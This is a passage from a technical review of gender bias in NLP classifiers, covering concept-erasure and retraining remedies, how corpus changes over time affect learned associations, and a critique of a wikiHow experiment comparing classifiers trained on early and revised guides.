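Methods designed to stop nonlinear classifiers from predicting gender also leave some information behind. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) compared several of them on the biographies, though not LEACE. After the most thorough of the earlier methods, neural networks could still predict gender with accuracy 8 points above the majority-class rate from BERT's ordinary vectors, and 14 points above it from those of a fine-tuned BERT.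 The paper's own method removes the information in many small steps and brings the accuracy close to the majority-class rate. It also reduces accuracy at predicting occupations, but less with vectors from newer models such as a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek. The loss therefore depends partly on how the model stores gender and occupation, not just on how closely the two are related in the world.

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) removed gender almost completely from GloVe, an older set of word vectors. The user chooses how many dimensions of the vectors to keep, and keeping fewer makes gender harder to recover. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train a network to produce new vectors that are independent of gender but, together with the person's gender, suffice to reconstruct the original vectors. They report a better trade-off than Akbari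 and colleagues' method. They also prove that gender is completely removed if both conditions hold perfectly, but the proof assumes that gender is unrelated to everything else in the text. In the biographies, gender is clearly related to occupation, so removing every trace of it must also remove some information about occupation, as Simai and colleagues acknowledge in general terms.

None of these methods suits a classifier whose label is gender, because erasing gender would erase what it is meant to predict. One would have to erase something narrower, such as whether a guide mentions cosmetics, and even that is closely related to the label. Such erasure can also reduce accuracy. When Ravuru and Srivastava used LEACE to erase word patterns from a film review classifier, accuracy fell from 92% to 72%, and BERT lost about 15 points on the sentence pairs.

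### Switching off single features with SHIFT

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced SHIFT, a method that allows a finer choice of what to remove. SHIFT uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's vectors into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these features respond to something a person can recognise, such as female pronouns. The researchers find the features that most influence the classifier's output, read the texts that activate each one, and switch off the features that seem irrelevant to the task.

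They made their main test deliberately hard by training a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. The training data therefore gave no evidence of whether the classifier should use occupation or gender. On a balanced test set, it named the right occupation only about 62% of the time. Switching off a few dozen features, mostly related to gender, raised its accuracy to about 88%. Retraining the output layer afterwards raised it to about 93%, roughly matching a classifier trained on balanced data. Unlike in the LEACE experiment, retraining did not bring back the reliance on gender.

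This result is impressive for a method that needs no counterexamples, but it depends on people's judgement of the features, and the test involved only two occupations and a very small language model. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) has since turned the procedure into an automatic test for comparing sparse autoencoders. It found that autoencoders that score better on the usual technical measures do not reliably perform better on practical tests. SHIFT's success on another classifier would therefore depend on finding an autoencoder that happens to separate the relevant features well.

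For the wikiHow task, SHIFT has an advantage over erasing gender as a whole, because a researcher could switch off a feature for cosmetics and keep one for sentences that address the reader as a girl. This works only if the autoencoder has learned the two features separately.

### Retraining on swapped, reweighted or balanced data

Training on examples with swapped gender words is the simplest remedy. Jentzsch and Turan trained some classifiers on a female and a male version of every review, both with the original rating, and trained others on reviews with the gender words deleted. They conclude that neither measure had a considerable effect and that the bias mostly comes from pretraining.

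This seems right for deletion, but the paper's figures are slightly more favorable to swapping. The average absolute difference fell in 15 of 21 comparisons, and the median change was a reduction of about a sixth. The only five classifiers without a significant preference for either gender had all trained on swapped reviews, but they also had twice as much training data. All 63 classifiers were between 77% and 84% accurate, so swapping did not severely damage the accuracy of any of them.

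When gender is the label, swapping the group terms means changing the label too. A guide for girls about makeup would get a copy that addresses guys and is labeled as a guide for men. Every other word would then occur equally often in both classes, so giving "makeup" any weight would not help a logistic regression tell them apart. However, the classifier would learn nothing useful for guides without group terms, and some of the copies would be absurd.

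Reweighting makes a cue uninformative without changing any text. Each training example counts more or less depending on how common its combination of cue $b$ and label $y$ is:

$$\text{weight}(b, y) = \frac{P(b)\,P(y)}{P(b, y)}$$

In the invented collection of 500 guides for each audience, "pink" occurs in 50 guides for women and 10 for men. Each of the 50 gets a weight of 0.6 and each of the 10 a weight of 3, so both sets count as 30 guides. The classifier then gains nothing from "pink" alone. But the ten guides for men now have a large influence, and so does anything else they happen to contain. Related words such as "skirt" also remain as informative as before unless someone reweights for them too.

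Retraining only the last layer, on a subset of the data in which the cue and the label are unrelated, takes less computation. Ravuru and Srivastava compared this with other remedies, using the patterns that UNMASK had found. One of these, product of experts, trains the main model alongside a simple model that receives only the shortcuts, so that the main model learns mostly what the shortcuts cannot explain. The table gives BERT's worst-group accuracy, averaged over three seeds.

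| Remedy | Sentence pairs | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 59% |
| Last layer retrained on balanced groups | 38% | 72% |
| Whole network retrained on balanced groups | 69% | 67% |
| Product of experts | 71% | 66% |
| Product of experts with reweighting | 73% | 65% |
| LEACE | 35% | 65% |

No remedy was best for both tasks. For the comments, retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy by 13 points and reduced overall accuracy only from 92.6% to 91.0%. For the sentence pairs, it reduced overall accuracy by 3.4 points and greatly reduced worst-group accuracy, though the size of that second drop is uncertain because the group has only 87 pairs. The researchers suggest that BERT already separates toxic from harmless comments well before the last layer, whereas the shortcuts in the sentence pairs affect all three labels in different ways. Product of experts with reweighting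 worked better for the sentence pairs. It reduced overall accuracy by at most 1.2 points and raised accuracy from 52% to 65% on a special set of pairs where word overlap is misleading.

A classifier that relies less on these patterns does not necessarily make fewer errors. When the researchers again edited the patterns out of sentence pairs, the edits affected the output of the BERT with the retrained last layer about 62% less than that of the original BERT, even though the retrained model's worst-group accuracy had collapsed. They tested only the patterns on their list, so it is unknown whether the retrained model had started relying on other shortcuts.

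Reducing reliance can also replace one kind of error with another. For each of the eight groups, a product of experts based on UNMASK's patterns was better at recognising harmless comments than versions based on simpler word lists, but worse at recognising toxic ones.

In adversarial training, a second classifier tries to predict gender from the model's vectors, and the main model learns to make it fail. In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022), a BERT model trained this way predicted occupations with about 85% accuracy, but a new classifier could still predict the person's gender from BERT's vectors with 99% accuracy. This alone does not prove that BERT used gender to predict occupations, but its gender gaps also closely followed the share of women in each occupation (correlation 0.83), much as in De-Arteaga and colleagues' original classifiers.

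## How corpora change over time and what that does to classifiers

Retraining a classifier on newer texts can change how much it relies on stereotypical words, even if nobody intends it. Whether it relies on them more or less depends on how the newer texts differ from the old ones. Researchers call such a difference a distribution shift, whether it is in the texts, the labels or the relation between the two.

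### Four ways for the data to change

Let $x$ be a text and $y$ its label. $P(x)$ describes how often each text occurs, $P(y)$ is the share of each label, and $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability of a label given the text. The table shows how four kinds of change affect these distributions.

| What happens | Example | $P(x)$ | $P(y)$ | $P(y \mid x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People write new texts differently | New guides for women mention "pink" less often | Changes | Can stay the same | Usually changes |
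| Editors revise existing texts | Someone deletes "men" from a guide for men | Changes | Stays the same | Usually changes |
| The mix of classes or sources changes | A website publishes more guides for men | Changes | Usually changes | Usually changes |
| Labelling changes | Annotators start to count a certain joke as sexist | Stays the same | Usually changes | Changes |

A change in the mix of classes is easily mistaken for a change in how people write. In the invented collection of 500 guides for each audience, "pink" occurs in 10% of guides for women and 2% of guides for men, so a guide that mentions it is for women with probability 0.83. With 993 guides for women and 209 for men, as in the wikiHow corpus, the probability is

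$$\frac{993 \times 0.10}{993 \times 0.10 + 209 \times 0.02} \approx 0.96$$

"Pink" now looks like much stronger evidence that a guide is for women, even though nobody has changed how they write guides. The next table adds a case where writers do change, and "pink" becomes half as common in guides for women. The last column gives the weight of "pink" towards women in a logistic regression with no other features.

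| Guides for women and men | "Pink" in guides for women | "Pink" in guides for men | $P(\text{women} \mid \text{pink})$ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | 10% | 2% | 0.83 | 1.69 |
| 993 and 209 | 10% | 2% | 0.96 | 1.69 |
| Equal numbers | 5% | 2% | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| 993 and 209 | 5% | 2% | 0.92 | 0.95 |

The mix of classes affects only the constant $b$ of the logistic regression, while the change in writing lowers the weight. Someone who compared an old, balanced collection (0.83) with a new, unbalanced one (0.92) would conclude that the association had strengthened, although the weight had fallen by almost half. In practice the weights are less stable than this, because 2% of 209 guides is only about four.

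Editing can also increase a classifier's reliance on a word that nobody edits. In the earlier extreme case, "girls" accompanies every mention of "pink" in guides for women, so "pink" doesn't help identify a female audience. If editors delete "girls" everywhere, "pink" is the only one of the two clues left, and its weight towards women rises to 1.69 even though it appears as often as before.

All this concerns retrained classifiers. An existing classifier keeps its weights, so a shift in the data can change its error rate but not what it has learned. Studies of change over time therefore measure two things: how an old classifier performs on new texts, and how a newly trained classifier differs from an old one.

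### Gender associations in books and in *Le Monde*

The longest records of how gendered language has moved come from word embeddings. These give each word one fixed vector, computed so that words from similar contexts have similar vectors. Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018), in *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, compared separate embeddings of American English for each decade from the 1910s to the 1990s. For a word with vector $w$, their measure amounts to

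$$\text{bias}(w) = \lVert w - m \rVert - \lVert w - f \rVert$$

where $m$ is the average vector of words such as "he" and $f$ that of words such as "she". A positive value means that the word is closer to the female words.

Occupation words were on average closer to the male words than to the female words, but the gap shrank steadily from the 1950s to the 1990s, as more women entered those occupations. Adjectives for competence, such as "logical", also became more associated with women from the 1960s on, by a small amount per decade. Adjectives for physical appearance did not move significantly. Individual words moved in both directions. "Hysterical" was among the five adjectives most associated with women in 1920 but was outside the top hundred in 1990, while "emotional" became more associated with women. The researchers warn against drawing strong conclusions from the rank of any one word,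 because the vectors are noisy.

*Stereotypical Gender Associations in Language Have Decreased Over Time* (Jones, Amin and colleagues, 2019) found a similar decline over a longer period. It used embeddings of digitised English books from 1800 to 2000 to measure how much closer words for family, career, science and the arts were to one gender than to the other. The average difference fell from 0.054 to 0.019. The differences shrank because women became more associated with career and men with family, while women's association with family and men's with career did not change significantly. For a classifier, "wedding" would then be weaker evidence of a woman than it was, although writers connect women with weddings as much as before.

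Researchers can use newspaper archives to measure how often each gender is mentioned separately from the words that go with it. In *Gender Gaps and Stereotypes in the Long Run*, De Courson, Richard and Bastin analysed 3.2 million articles that the French newspaper *Le Monde* published between 1944 and 2024. Men's share of the people mentioned fell from 94% to 74%. They also analysed the verbs that introduce quotations, such as "whisper" and "sigh", which are used more often for women, and "declare" and "predict", which are used more often for men. They measured stereotyping as the spread, across all verbs, of the log odds ratio between female and male speakers.

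Men's share of mentions ($P(y)$) and stereotyping in the verbs (the association between words and labels) changed at different times. Stereotyping was already falling in the 1950s and 1960s, when men's share barely changed. Since about 2010, men's share has fallen faster than ever, but stereotyping has stopped declining. A classifier that guessed a speaker's gender from the verb would therefore have needed a new constant after 2010 but roughly the same weights.

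The early decline in stereotyping may be partly an artefact of small samples. Men accounted for 98% of quotations at the start, so each verb had few quotations from women. Odds ratios based on small counts vary more by chance, which by itself widens their spread.

### Why a trend in word vectors does not settle the matter

Despite the evidence from the books, a classifier trained on newer text might rely on stereotypes at least as much as one trained on older text, for several reasons.

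Embeddings record which words occur near each other, while a classifier learns which words go with a label, so a word can lose its association with "she" in books and still be a good clue to the audience of a how-to guide. The weight a classifier gives a word also depends on the other clues in the texts, as the example of "pink" and "girls" shows. And the average gender association of a list of words can fall without any change in the words that matter most for a particular task. In the wikiHow guides, many of the stereotypical clues to a female audience are about appearance, and Garg and colleagues found no trend for appearance adjectives.

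Another problem, which Jones and colleagues point out, is that their books come from university libraries, whose choices may not represent everything in print. If libraries bought more technical books over time, the average association could change even if novelists and journalists did not change how they wrote.

The bias measurements are also less reliable than a smooth curve suggests. Spliethöver, Keiff and Wachsmuth (2022), in *No Word Embedding Model Is Perfect*, computed embeddings in four ways from over 500,000 articles by 47 American news outlets and checked whether the measured bias differed between liberal and conservative outlets as psychological research would predict. The standard method did not match these predictions well, and the alternatives came closer without fully matching them. The predictions are themselves uncertain, but the disagreement between methods is a problem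 even if they are wrong. Rare words also get less reliable vectors. If a newspaper begins to write about women much more often, as *Le Monde* did, the vectors for female words improve, and the measured bias may change for that reason alone.

### Swedish tweets before and after #MeToo

A more direct approach is to train a classifier on texts from one period and apply it to later texts. Moricz (2019) did this in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Recapture Norms* to test whether #MeToo, the campaign in which women reported sexual harassment online, had changed how people in Sweden write about women and men.

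Moricz collected Swedish tweets that contained either "he" or "she", replaced the pronoun with a blank, and trained an LSTM to fill it in. The label is the gender of the person the tweet is about, not of its author. To make the classifier use subtler clues, Moricz hid first names and merged pairs such as "mum" and "dad" into a single artificial word. The training tweets dated from the year before May 2017. The classifier learned to associate words about football with men, and "makeup", "pink" and "dress" with women.

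The classifier then labelled about a million tweets from the following year, with #MeToo in October 2017 roughly in the middle. Moricz left out tweets with that hashtag or related ones so that the debate would not affect the result. Compared with the same calendar days a year earlier, accuracy was 1.5 percentage points lower after #MeToo than before it. Moricz interprets this as a sign that people were following the gender norms of the previous year less closely.

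However, the change in the mix of classes is enough to explain the drop. Three quarters of the tweets were about men, and Moricz had tuned the classifier for overall accuracy, so it usually answered "he". It was right about 96% of the "he" tweets and only 21% of the "she" tweets. After #MeToo, the share of "she" tweets rose by 2.2 points. Even if people had gone on describing women and men exactly as before, accuracy would have changed by

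$$0.022 \times (0.213 - 0.963) \approx -0.016$$

or about 1.6 points. Moricz mentions the additional tweets about women as a possible cause but still treats the drop as a change in norms. Within each class, the results point the other way. Accuracy rose by 2.0 points for tweets about women and fell by 0.5 points for tweets about men, so an average that counted both classes equally would have gone up slightly.

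The language did change somewhat. The classifier's average probability of "she" rose by 1.3 points in tweets about women and by 0.7 points in tweets about men, though the second rise is less certain. Users were apparently describing both genders in terms previously more typical of women, but a decline in talk about football could also have raised the averages.

Some of the controls in this study are worth copying. Comparing with the previous year removes seasonal effects, such as the football calendar. Restricting the comparison to changes within individual users' tweets still gave a drop of 1.2 points, so the arrival of new users does not explain the drop. Moricz also trained a second network to choose between "I" and "we", a task #MeToo would not obviously affect. Its accuracy stayed stable, so a general change in the language is an unlikely explanation. But none of these controls holds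 the share of "she" tweets constant, as scoring the classes separately from the start would have done.

### Abusive tweets and a cooking show

Jin, Mu and colleagues (2023) kept the class shares constant in *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection*. They split each of five collections of posts, labelled as abusive or not, in two ways. In the random split, training and test posts came from the same period. In the chronological split, the classifier trained on the oldest 70% of each class and was tested on the newest 15%. The table gives macro F1, averaged over five seeds, for RoBERTa on the English collections and for versions of BERT on the others.

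| Collection | Time span | Random split | Chronological split | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, sexism and racism | 33 months | 0.833 | 0.663 | 0.169 |
| Italian, hate speech | 26 months | 0.749 | 0.651 | 0.097 |
| Spanish, hate speech | 10 months | 0.734 | 0.727 | 0.008 |
| Chinese, sexism | 8 years | 0.775 | 0.768 | 0.007 |
| English, general abuse | 10 days | 0.885 | 0.880 | 0.005 |

Longer periods mostly went with larger drops, but the Chinese collection spans eight years and has one of the smallest. How the posts were collected seems to matter more than how long a period they cover. The Chinese posts came from searches for general terms such as "feminism". The English collection with the largest drop came partly from searches for an Australian cooking show, *My Kitchen Rules*, and viewers' attacks on two of its contestants fell mostly in the test period. Classifiers whose training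 data didn't include the contestants' names tended to label these tweets harmless. For a version of RoBERTa already trained on hate speech, the share of abusive tweets detected fell from 84% to 40%.

Jin and colleagues conclude that changes of topic cause most of the decline. To test this, they deleted words specific to certain topics and events, which reduced the drop for this second model from 0.129 to 0.097. This result supports their conclusion less than it seems to, because the gap narrowed only when both scores fell. The score on the random split fell from 0.876 to 0.818, more than the score on the chronological split, which fell from 0.747 to 0.721. Deleting the words made the classifier worse at the old topics without improving it on the new ones. The examples of misclassified tweets are better evidence for their explanation.

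The two test sets may also differ in difficulty, which weakens the comparison. The researchers also tested OpenAssistant, a general language model that was given instructions but not trained on the collection. The date of the training tweets could not affect it, yet it scored 0.07 higher on the chronological test set than on the random one. The newer tweets contained more swear words, which may have made them easier for this model. A difference between the two splits can therefore combine the effect of older training data with a difference in test difficulty.

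These results don't show that classifiers became more or less dependent on stereotypical words. A drop in accuracy on later texts is a sign that something the classifier relied on has changed, and in this case that was mainly who was in the news.

### Language models from successive periods

The language model a classifier is built on can also carry associations from a particular period. In *Evaluating Short-Term Temporal Fluctuations of Social Biases in Social Media Data*, Zhou, Bollegala and Camacho-Collados (2024) tested TimeLMs, a series of RoBERTa models that a team including Camacho-Collados had updated every three months with new English tweets. They used the models from 2020 to 2022 and two benchmarks of stereotypical sentences and their opposites, on which a score of 50 means no preference and a higher score means a preference for the stereotype.

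The overall scores hardly changed, but the scores for some kinds of bias did. On one benchmark, the score for religion rose from 51 to 63 in two years. The gender score averaged 48.6 on one benchmark and 58.0 on the other, with standard deviations over time of 2.2 and 2.5. The benchmarks therefore give different results on whether these models prefer gender stereotypes, and the gap between them is much larger than the variation in either gender score over time.

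To find out whether the tweets themselves had changed, the researchers calculated how often tweets containing common female and male first names were negative rather than positive. As a control, which many such studies lack, they drew five random samples from a single three-month period, each a fifth of the tweets, and repeated the calculation.

| | Female names | Male names |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation between random samples from one period | 0.16 | 0.19 |
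| Standard deviation between periods | 2.03 | 0.84 |

The periods differ far more than random samples do, so the tweets did change. But the control covers only the tweets, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. They did not train several models on the same period, which would be expensive, so the movements of two or three points in the models' scores could be due to random variation in training. The apparent stability is also hard to interpret because each model continued from the previous one and retained much of what it had learned from older text, which would dampen any change.

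Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books*, avoided this chain by fine-tuning separate copies of larger models, including Llama 3 70B, on bestselling novels from each decade between the 1950s and the 2010s. The models completed sentences such as "The CEO of the company I am interviewing for is". In these completions, the share of women in leadership roles rose from 8% with novels from the 1950s to 22% with novels from the 2010s. The rise was not steady, since the share was only 4% just before it increased to 12% in the 1990s.

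Because all copies of the model started from the same point, any systematic differences between them must come from the novels. But the novels differ in more than their date. There are 64 from the 1950s and 97 from the 1990s, and more of the recent ones are by women, so the mix of sources changes too. Depending on the decade, 59% to 92% of the novels also appear in Books3, a collection developers have used to train language models, and the model may therefore have learned the recent novels better before fine-tuning. With 50 responses to each prompt, a few answers can also visibly change a percentage.

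A more basic problem is that the models were originally trained on modern text. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood (2025) reports that a modern model shown examples of old prose still did not write convincingly in the style of the period. After fine-tuning, its output fooled an automated judge, but human readers could still tell it from real period prose.

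An alternative is to train a model from scratch on old text only. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Language Model from 1913*, using 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. Later text is hard to keep out because scanned books contain library stamps and modern catalogue notes. An earlier model with a supposed cut-off of 1930 could name the American president of 1936. Instruction training also brings in modern language, so Luo and colleagues built the model's sample answers from the wording of old documents.

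The 1913 model would be a good starting point for studying old gender associations, but if its associations differed from a modern model's, the cause could be ability rather than period. On a test of easy science questions, the 1913 model was right 43% of the time and a smaller modern model 77%. Comparing similar models with successive cut-offs would be fairer. Luo and colleagues mention families of models with yearly cut-offs between 2000 and 2024, and a family based on BERT with cut-offs between 1900 and 1963. Each model in a family could be fine-tuned on the same labelled guides, so that only the period of the pretraining text varied.

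Results also depend on how a model is tested. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models represent the years from 1831 to 1930. Models trained only on historical text did best when scored on the probabilities they gave to possible answers, but commercial models were better at writing answers freely. Probabilities are therefore probably the better basis for comparing gender associations too. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a model of Classical Chinese with a cut-off of 1840, warns that the model reproduces its sources' views on gender. This is to be expected, but the warning does not show how strong those views are in the model.

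### Training and testing on every period

Many of these problems call for a crossed design, in which researchers train a classifier on each period and test it on every period. *Drift Happens* (2026) calls the resulting grid of scores a temporal drift matrix. Let $M_{ij}$ be the score of a classifier trained on period $i$ and tested on period $j$. Here is an invented example with two periods.

| | Early test texts | Late test texts |
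|---|---|---|
| Trained on early texts | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Trained on late texts | 0.74 | 0.70 |

Both classifiers do worse on the late test texts, so those texts are harder. The classifier trained on late texts scores 0.04 higher on them than the one trained on early texts. If each classifier were tested only on texts from its own period, the score would fall from 0.80 to 0.70, and the drop could be wrongly attributed to the late training texts. Comparing scores within a column of the grid isolates the effect of training, because the test texts are the same.

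*Examining and Adapting Time for Multilingual Classification via Mixture of Temporal Experts* (2025) uses this design with four periods and three repetitions. For each test period, the researchers compared classifiers trained on other periods with the one trained on that period. In English, French and Danish, classifiers trained on the first period lost more than 3% when tested on the last. Periods close together usually differed less, as one would expect if the language changed gradually.

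The grid can hold a measure of reliance instead of a score, such as the average change in log-odds when a researcher removes stereotypical words from the test texts. If the change is larger in both columns for the classifier trained on late texts, the late training texts have increased the reliance. If it is larger in only one column, the result depends on which texts the researcher edits.

Even a full grid shows only that the training sets had different effects, not that time was the reason. Chance is the first thing to exclude. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation $s$, and there are $k$ seeds for each training set, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

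$$s\sqrt{\frac{2}{k}}$$

With $s = 0.03$ and five seeds, the standard error of the difference is 0.019, so a difference of 0.04 would be barely convincing. More seeds reduce this error but not the error from having a limited number of texts. A reshuffling test covers both. The researcher pools the texts from the two periods, divides them at random into two sets of the original sizes, trains a model on each, and repeats this many times. If time has a real effect, the difference between the models for the two periods should exceed nearly all the differences between models trained on the random sets. This test applies Zhou and colleagues' control for texts to the models trained on them.

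The training sets should also be equally large. *Drift Happens* trains each classifier on all the data up to a certain date, as many companies would, but this gives the later classifiers more data as well as newer data. The class proportions need to match too, as the Swedish tweets show, or the researcher should at least report results for each class separately.

Matching topics is harder, and it changes what the comparison measures. Suppose a website now publishes fewer guides about makeup. A classifier trained on the newer guides may rely less on the word "makeup", which is a real effect of the change in the corpus. Sampling the same number of guides on each topic from both periods removes this effect and leaves the effect of how people write about each topic. Both results are useful, but only the matched one is evidence that writers have become less stereotypical. Comparing more than two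 periods also helps, because a single event, such as a television show, can make any two periods differ.

Two versions of the same documents come closest to a perfect match, because the number of documents, their subjects and their labels all stay the same. But both versions of a document have to be in the training set or both in the test set. Otherwise a classifier trained on early versions could recognise a revised test document by its unchanged sentences.

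## The wikiHow experiment with early and revised guides

wikiHow keeps the old versions of its guides. In 2025, Fanton and colleagues trained classifiers on early and on revised versions of the same guides, and concluded that those trained on the revised text rely more on stereotypical words. Some of their results point that way, but the evidence is too thin to establish it.

### What editors change

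Most edits on wikiHow probably have little to do with gender. For *wikiHowToImprove*, Anthonio, Bhat and Roth (2020) downloaded the edit histories of 246,696 guides in June 2019 and had two students sort 100 edited sentences by the kind of change. One student found 45 edits that added or changed information, and the other found 58. About 20 edits deleted information, and most of the rest corrected the language or rephrased the sentence. In a typical example, an editor replaced "them" with "your parents".

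Editors can still make a guide more or less gendered without meaning to. In *A Diachronic Analysis of Gender-Neutral Language on wikiHow*, Suhr and Roth (2024) used a program to check 11 million versions of 256,455 guides against a fixed list of gendered words, such as "he", "congressman" and "girlfriend". By this measure, 76.4% of the guides were gender-neutral in their first version and 74% in their latest. Of the edits that changed a guide's label, 51.6% changed it to "gendered".

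The fall of 2.4 percentage points in neutral guides and the 51.6% share of switches to "gendered" reflect the same change. A guide can switch back and forth, but its switches to "gendered" can outnumber its switches to "neutral" by at most one. The fall is a net loss of about 6,200 neutral guides, so there must have been about 6,200 more switches to "gendered" than to "neutral". That accounts for the whole difference between 51.6% and 48.4% if there were roughly 190,000 switches. The 51.6% therefore adds no evidence of a trend, though it does show that editors remove gendered wording almost as often as they add it. One guide, *How to Put Hot Outfits Together*, started neutral, switched 12 times and ended neutral.

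Longer texts may explain some of the fall. Many edits add information, and one gendered word can be enough to make a whole guide count as gendered. If every sentence had a 1% chance of containing such a word, 76% of guides with 27 sentences would be neutral, compared with 74% of guides with 30 sentences.

The program's accuracy on ordinary guides is also unknown. Suhr and Roth tested it on 129 guides labelled by hand, and it recognised 99 of the 100 gendered guides but only 15 of the 29 neutral ones. These guides were unusual because they came from a search for edits whose comments mentioned gender, and some discuss gendered words without using them about anyone. The error rate on neutral guides can't be typical of the website, since a program that missed about half of them could not have labelled 76% of all guides as neutral.

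The word list contains group terms and pronouns but not stereotypical attributes, so a guide full of makeup advice can count as neutral. The study suggests that editing does not generally remove explicit gender words from wikiHow, but it does not show how editing affects words like "pink".

### Two versions of 1,202 guides

Fanton and colleagues used the audience corpus from 2023 and retrieved an early version of each guide, usually the first. For fifteen guides, the first version had fewer than 20 words, so they used the second, third or fourth instead.

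The revised texts come from a June 2019 download, while each early text dates from when someone started its guide. The early version of one guide can therefore be newer than the revised version of another. The experiment tests the effects of editing, and only indirectly how language changed between two periods.

The researchers fine-tuned three models on 961 of the guides: RoBERTa, a cased BERT (which distinguishes capital from lowercase letters) and an uncased BERT (which does not). They trained each model once on the early texts and once on the revised ones, and each time tested it on the version it was trained on. The table gives macro F1.

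| Model | Early guides, development set | Early guides, test set | Revised guides, development set | Revised guides, test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| BERT, cased | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| BERT, uncased | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

All three test scores are lower for the revised guides, but the test set has only about 21 guides for men. One more correct answer among those would raise macro F1 by nearly 0.02. The drop is equivalent to about one more misclassified guide each for RoBERTa and uncased BERT, and three or four for cased BERT. The researchers describe performance as relatively stable, which seems right.

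### Which words entered and left the lists

To see what the classifiers had learned, the researchers scored the words with integrated gradients, averaged the scores and took the 20 highest-scoring tokens for each audience. They published two comparisons, each omitting tokens that appeared on both lists.

One comparison uses the classifier with the best development score for each version, which was uncased BERT for the early guides and RoBERTa for the revised ones. The other uses RoBERTa for both. The table shows both comparisons, with punctuation marks left out.

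| Comparison | Audience | Only on the early list | Only on the revised list |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa and RoBERTa | Women | make, friends, and, to, parents, yourself, not, are | she, her, makeup, Girl, pretty, the, pink, skirt |
| RoBERTa and RoBERTa | Men | hair, shirt, shirts, 3, Guys, 4, Hair, work, jeans, we, 2, wear, Tips | him, He, he, his, male, gentleman, kid, Guy, partner, teenage, Boy, professional, nerd |
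| BERT and RoBERTa | Women | friends, skirt, mascara, woman, parents, lipstick, yourself, make, friend, earring, female | Girls, you, she, You, Girl, Make, pretty, it, the, pink |
| BERT and RoBERTa | Men | hair, people, person, can, shirt, music, for, this, the, skin, is, who | him, He, male, gentleman, kid, Guy, Men, partner, teenager, Boy, professional, nerd |

The RoBERTa comparison fits the researchers' conclusion well. After revision, the women's list gains "makeup", "pretty", "pink" and "skirt", and the men's list gains "gentleman" and "nerd". None of the words that left the women's list is obviously stereotypical. Those that left the men's list include "hair" and "jeans", which few people would call masculine.

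The comparison between BERT and RoBERTa points the other way for women. "Skirt", "mascara", "lipstick" and "earring" appear only on the early list, and "pretty" and "pink" only on the revised one. Fanton and colleagues mention the first three words, but only to show that the early women's list is more stereotypical than the early men's list. They don't discuss the fact that it also looks more stereotypical than the revised women's list.

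The published lists contain a mistake. "Skirt" is among revised RoBERTa's top words in one comparison, so it should have been excluded from the other as a shared word. Even without "skirt", the early BERT list has three stereotypical words and the revised RoBERTa list has two.

### Whether reliance on stereotypes grew

To conclude from these lists that editing made the classifiers more dependent on stereotypes, one has to accept four premises:

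- The classifiers being compared differ only in which version of the guides they trained on.
- Another training run would produce much the same list.
- A word that enters the top 20 has become more important to the classifier.
- The evidence the classifier uses has shifted towards stereotypical words in particular.

The premise about training is false for the comparison between BERT and RoBERTa. When BERT was trained on the early guides, its list for women contained "skirt", "mascara", "lipstick", "earring" and, by implication, "makeup". When RoBERTa was trained on the same texts, neither "makeup" nor "skirt" made its top 20. Changing the model therefore changed the stereotypical words about as much as revising all the guides did.

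Even the two RoBERTa classifiers may have used different training settings. For each classifier, the researchers tried three combinations of learning rate, batch size and random seed, and kept the one with the best development score. The options were two learning rates (one ten times the other), batch sizes of four and eight, and three seeds. Over the five passes, a batch size of four means about 1,200 updates, and a batch size of eight about 600. The paper does not report which combinations were kept, so the settings could account for some of the differences between the lists.

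Nor is it clear that a second run would give the same words. Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, fine-tuned pairs of classifiers on the same data with the same settings. Only the random starting values of the layers on top of the pretrained model differed. The two classifiers in a pair agreed on the vast majority of predictions. The researchers then took the highest-scoring quarter of the tokens in each text and measured the overlap with the Jaccard similarity, which for two sets $A$ and $B$ is

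$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

For RoBERTa and integrated gradients, the average was between 0.35 and 0.51, depending on the dataset. In the wikiHow comparison, the early and revised RoBERTa lists for women share 11 of their 20 tokens ($11/29 \approx 0.38$), and the lists for men share 7 ($7/33 \approx 0.21$).

The women's lists overlap about as much as Zafar and colleagues found for two runs on identical data, and the men's lists overlap less. This comparison is rough because their figures are for single texts, and averaging over many guides should make a list more stable. But most of the new stereotypical words are on the women's list, where the overlap looks least unusual.

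More runs would settle the matter, because the published lists come from a single selected run per version of the wikiHow guides. Even 20 runs on each version would show how often "pink" reaches the top 20. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) fine-tuned 200 models per dataset that differed only in their seed, kept those with similar accuracy, and compared word scores on texts where all of these models made the same prediction.

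The premise that new words have become more important is doubtful because a ranking has a fixed number of places. Early RoBERTa's lists contain many tokens with no obvious link to gender, such as "and", "to" and the digits 2, 3 and 4. If these lost influence, "pink" could move up even if its own score stayed the same.

"Tips" may be a case of this, because it heads a section near the end of many wikiHow guides and these models accept only 512 tokens. The heading would fall within that limit in a short early version but not in a longer revised one. The digits could likewise come from how early writers numbered their steps.

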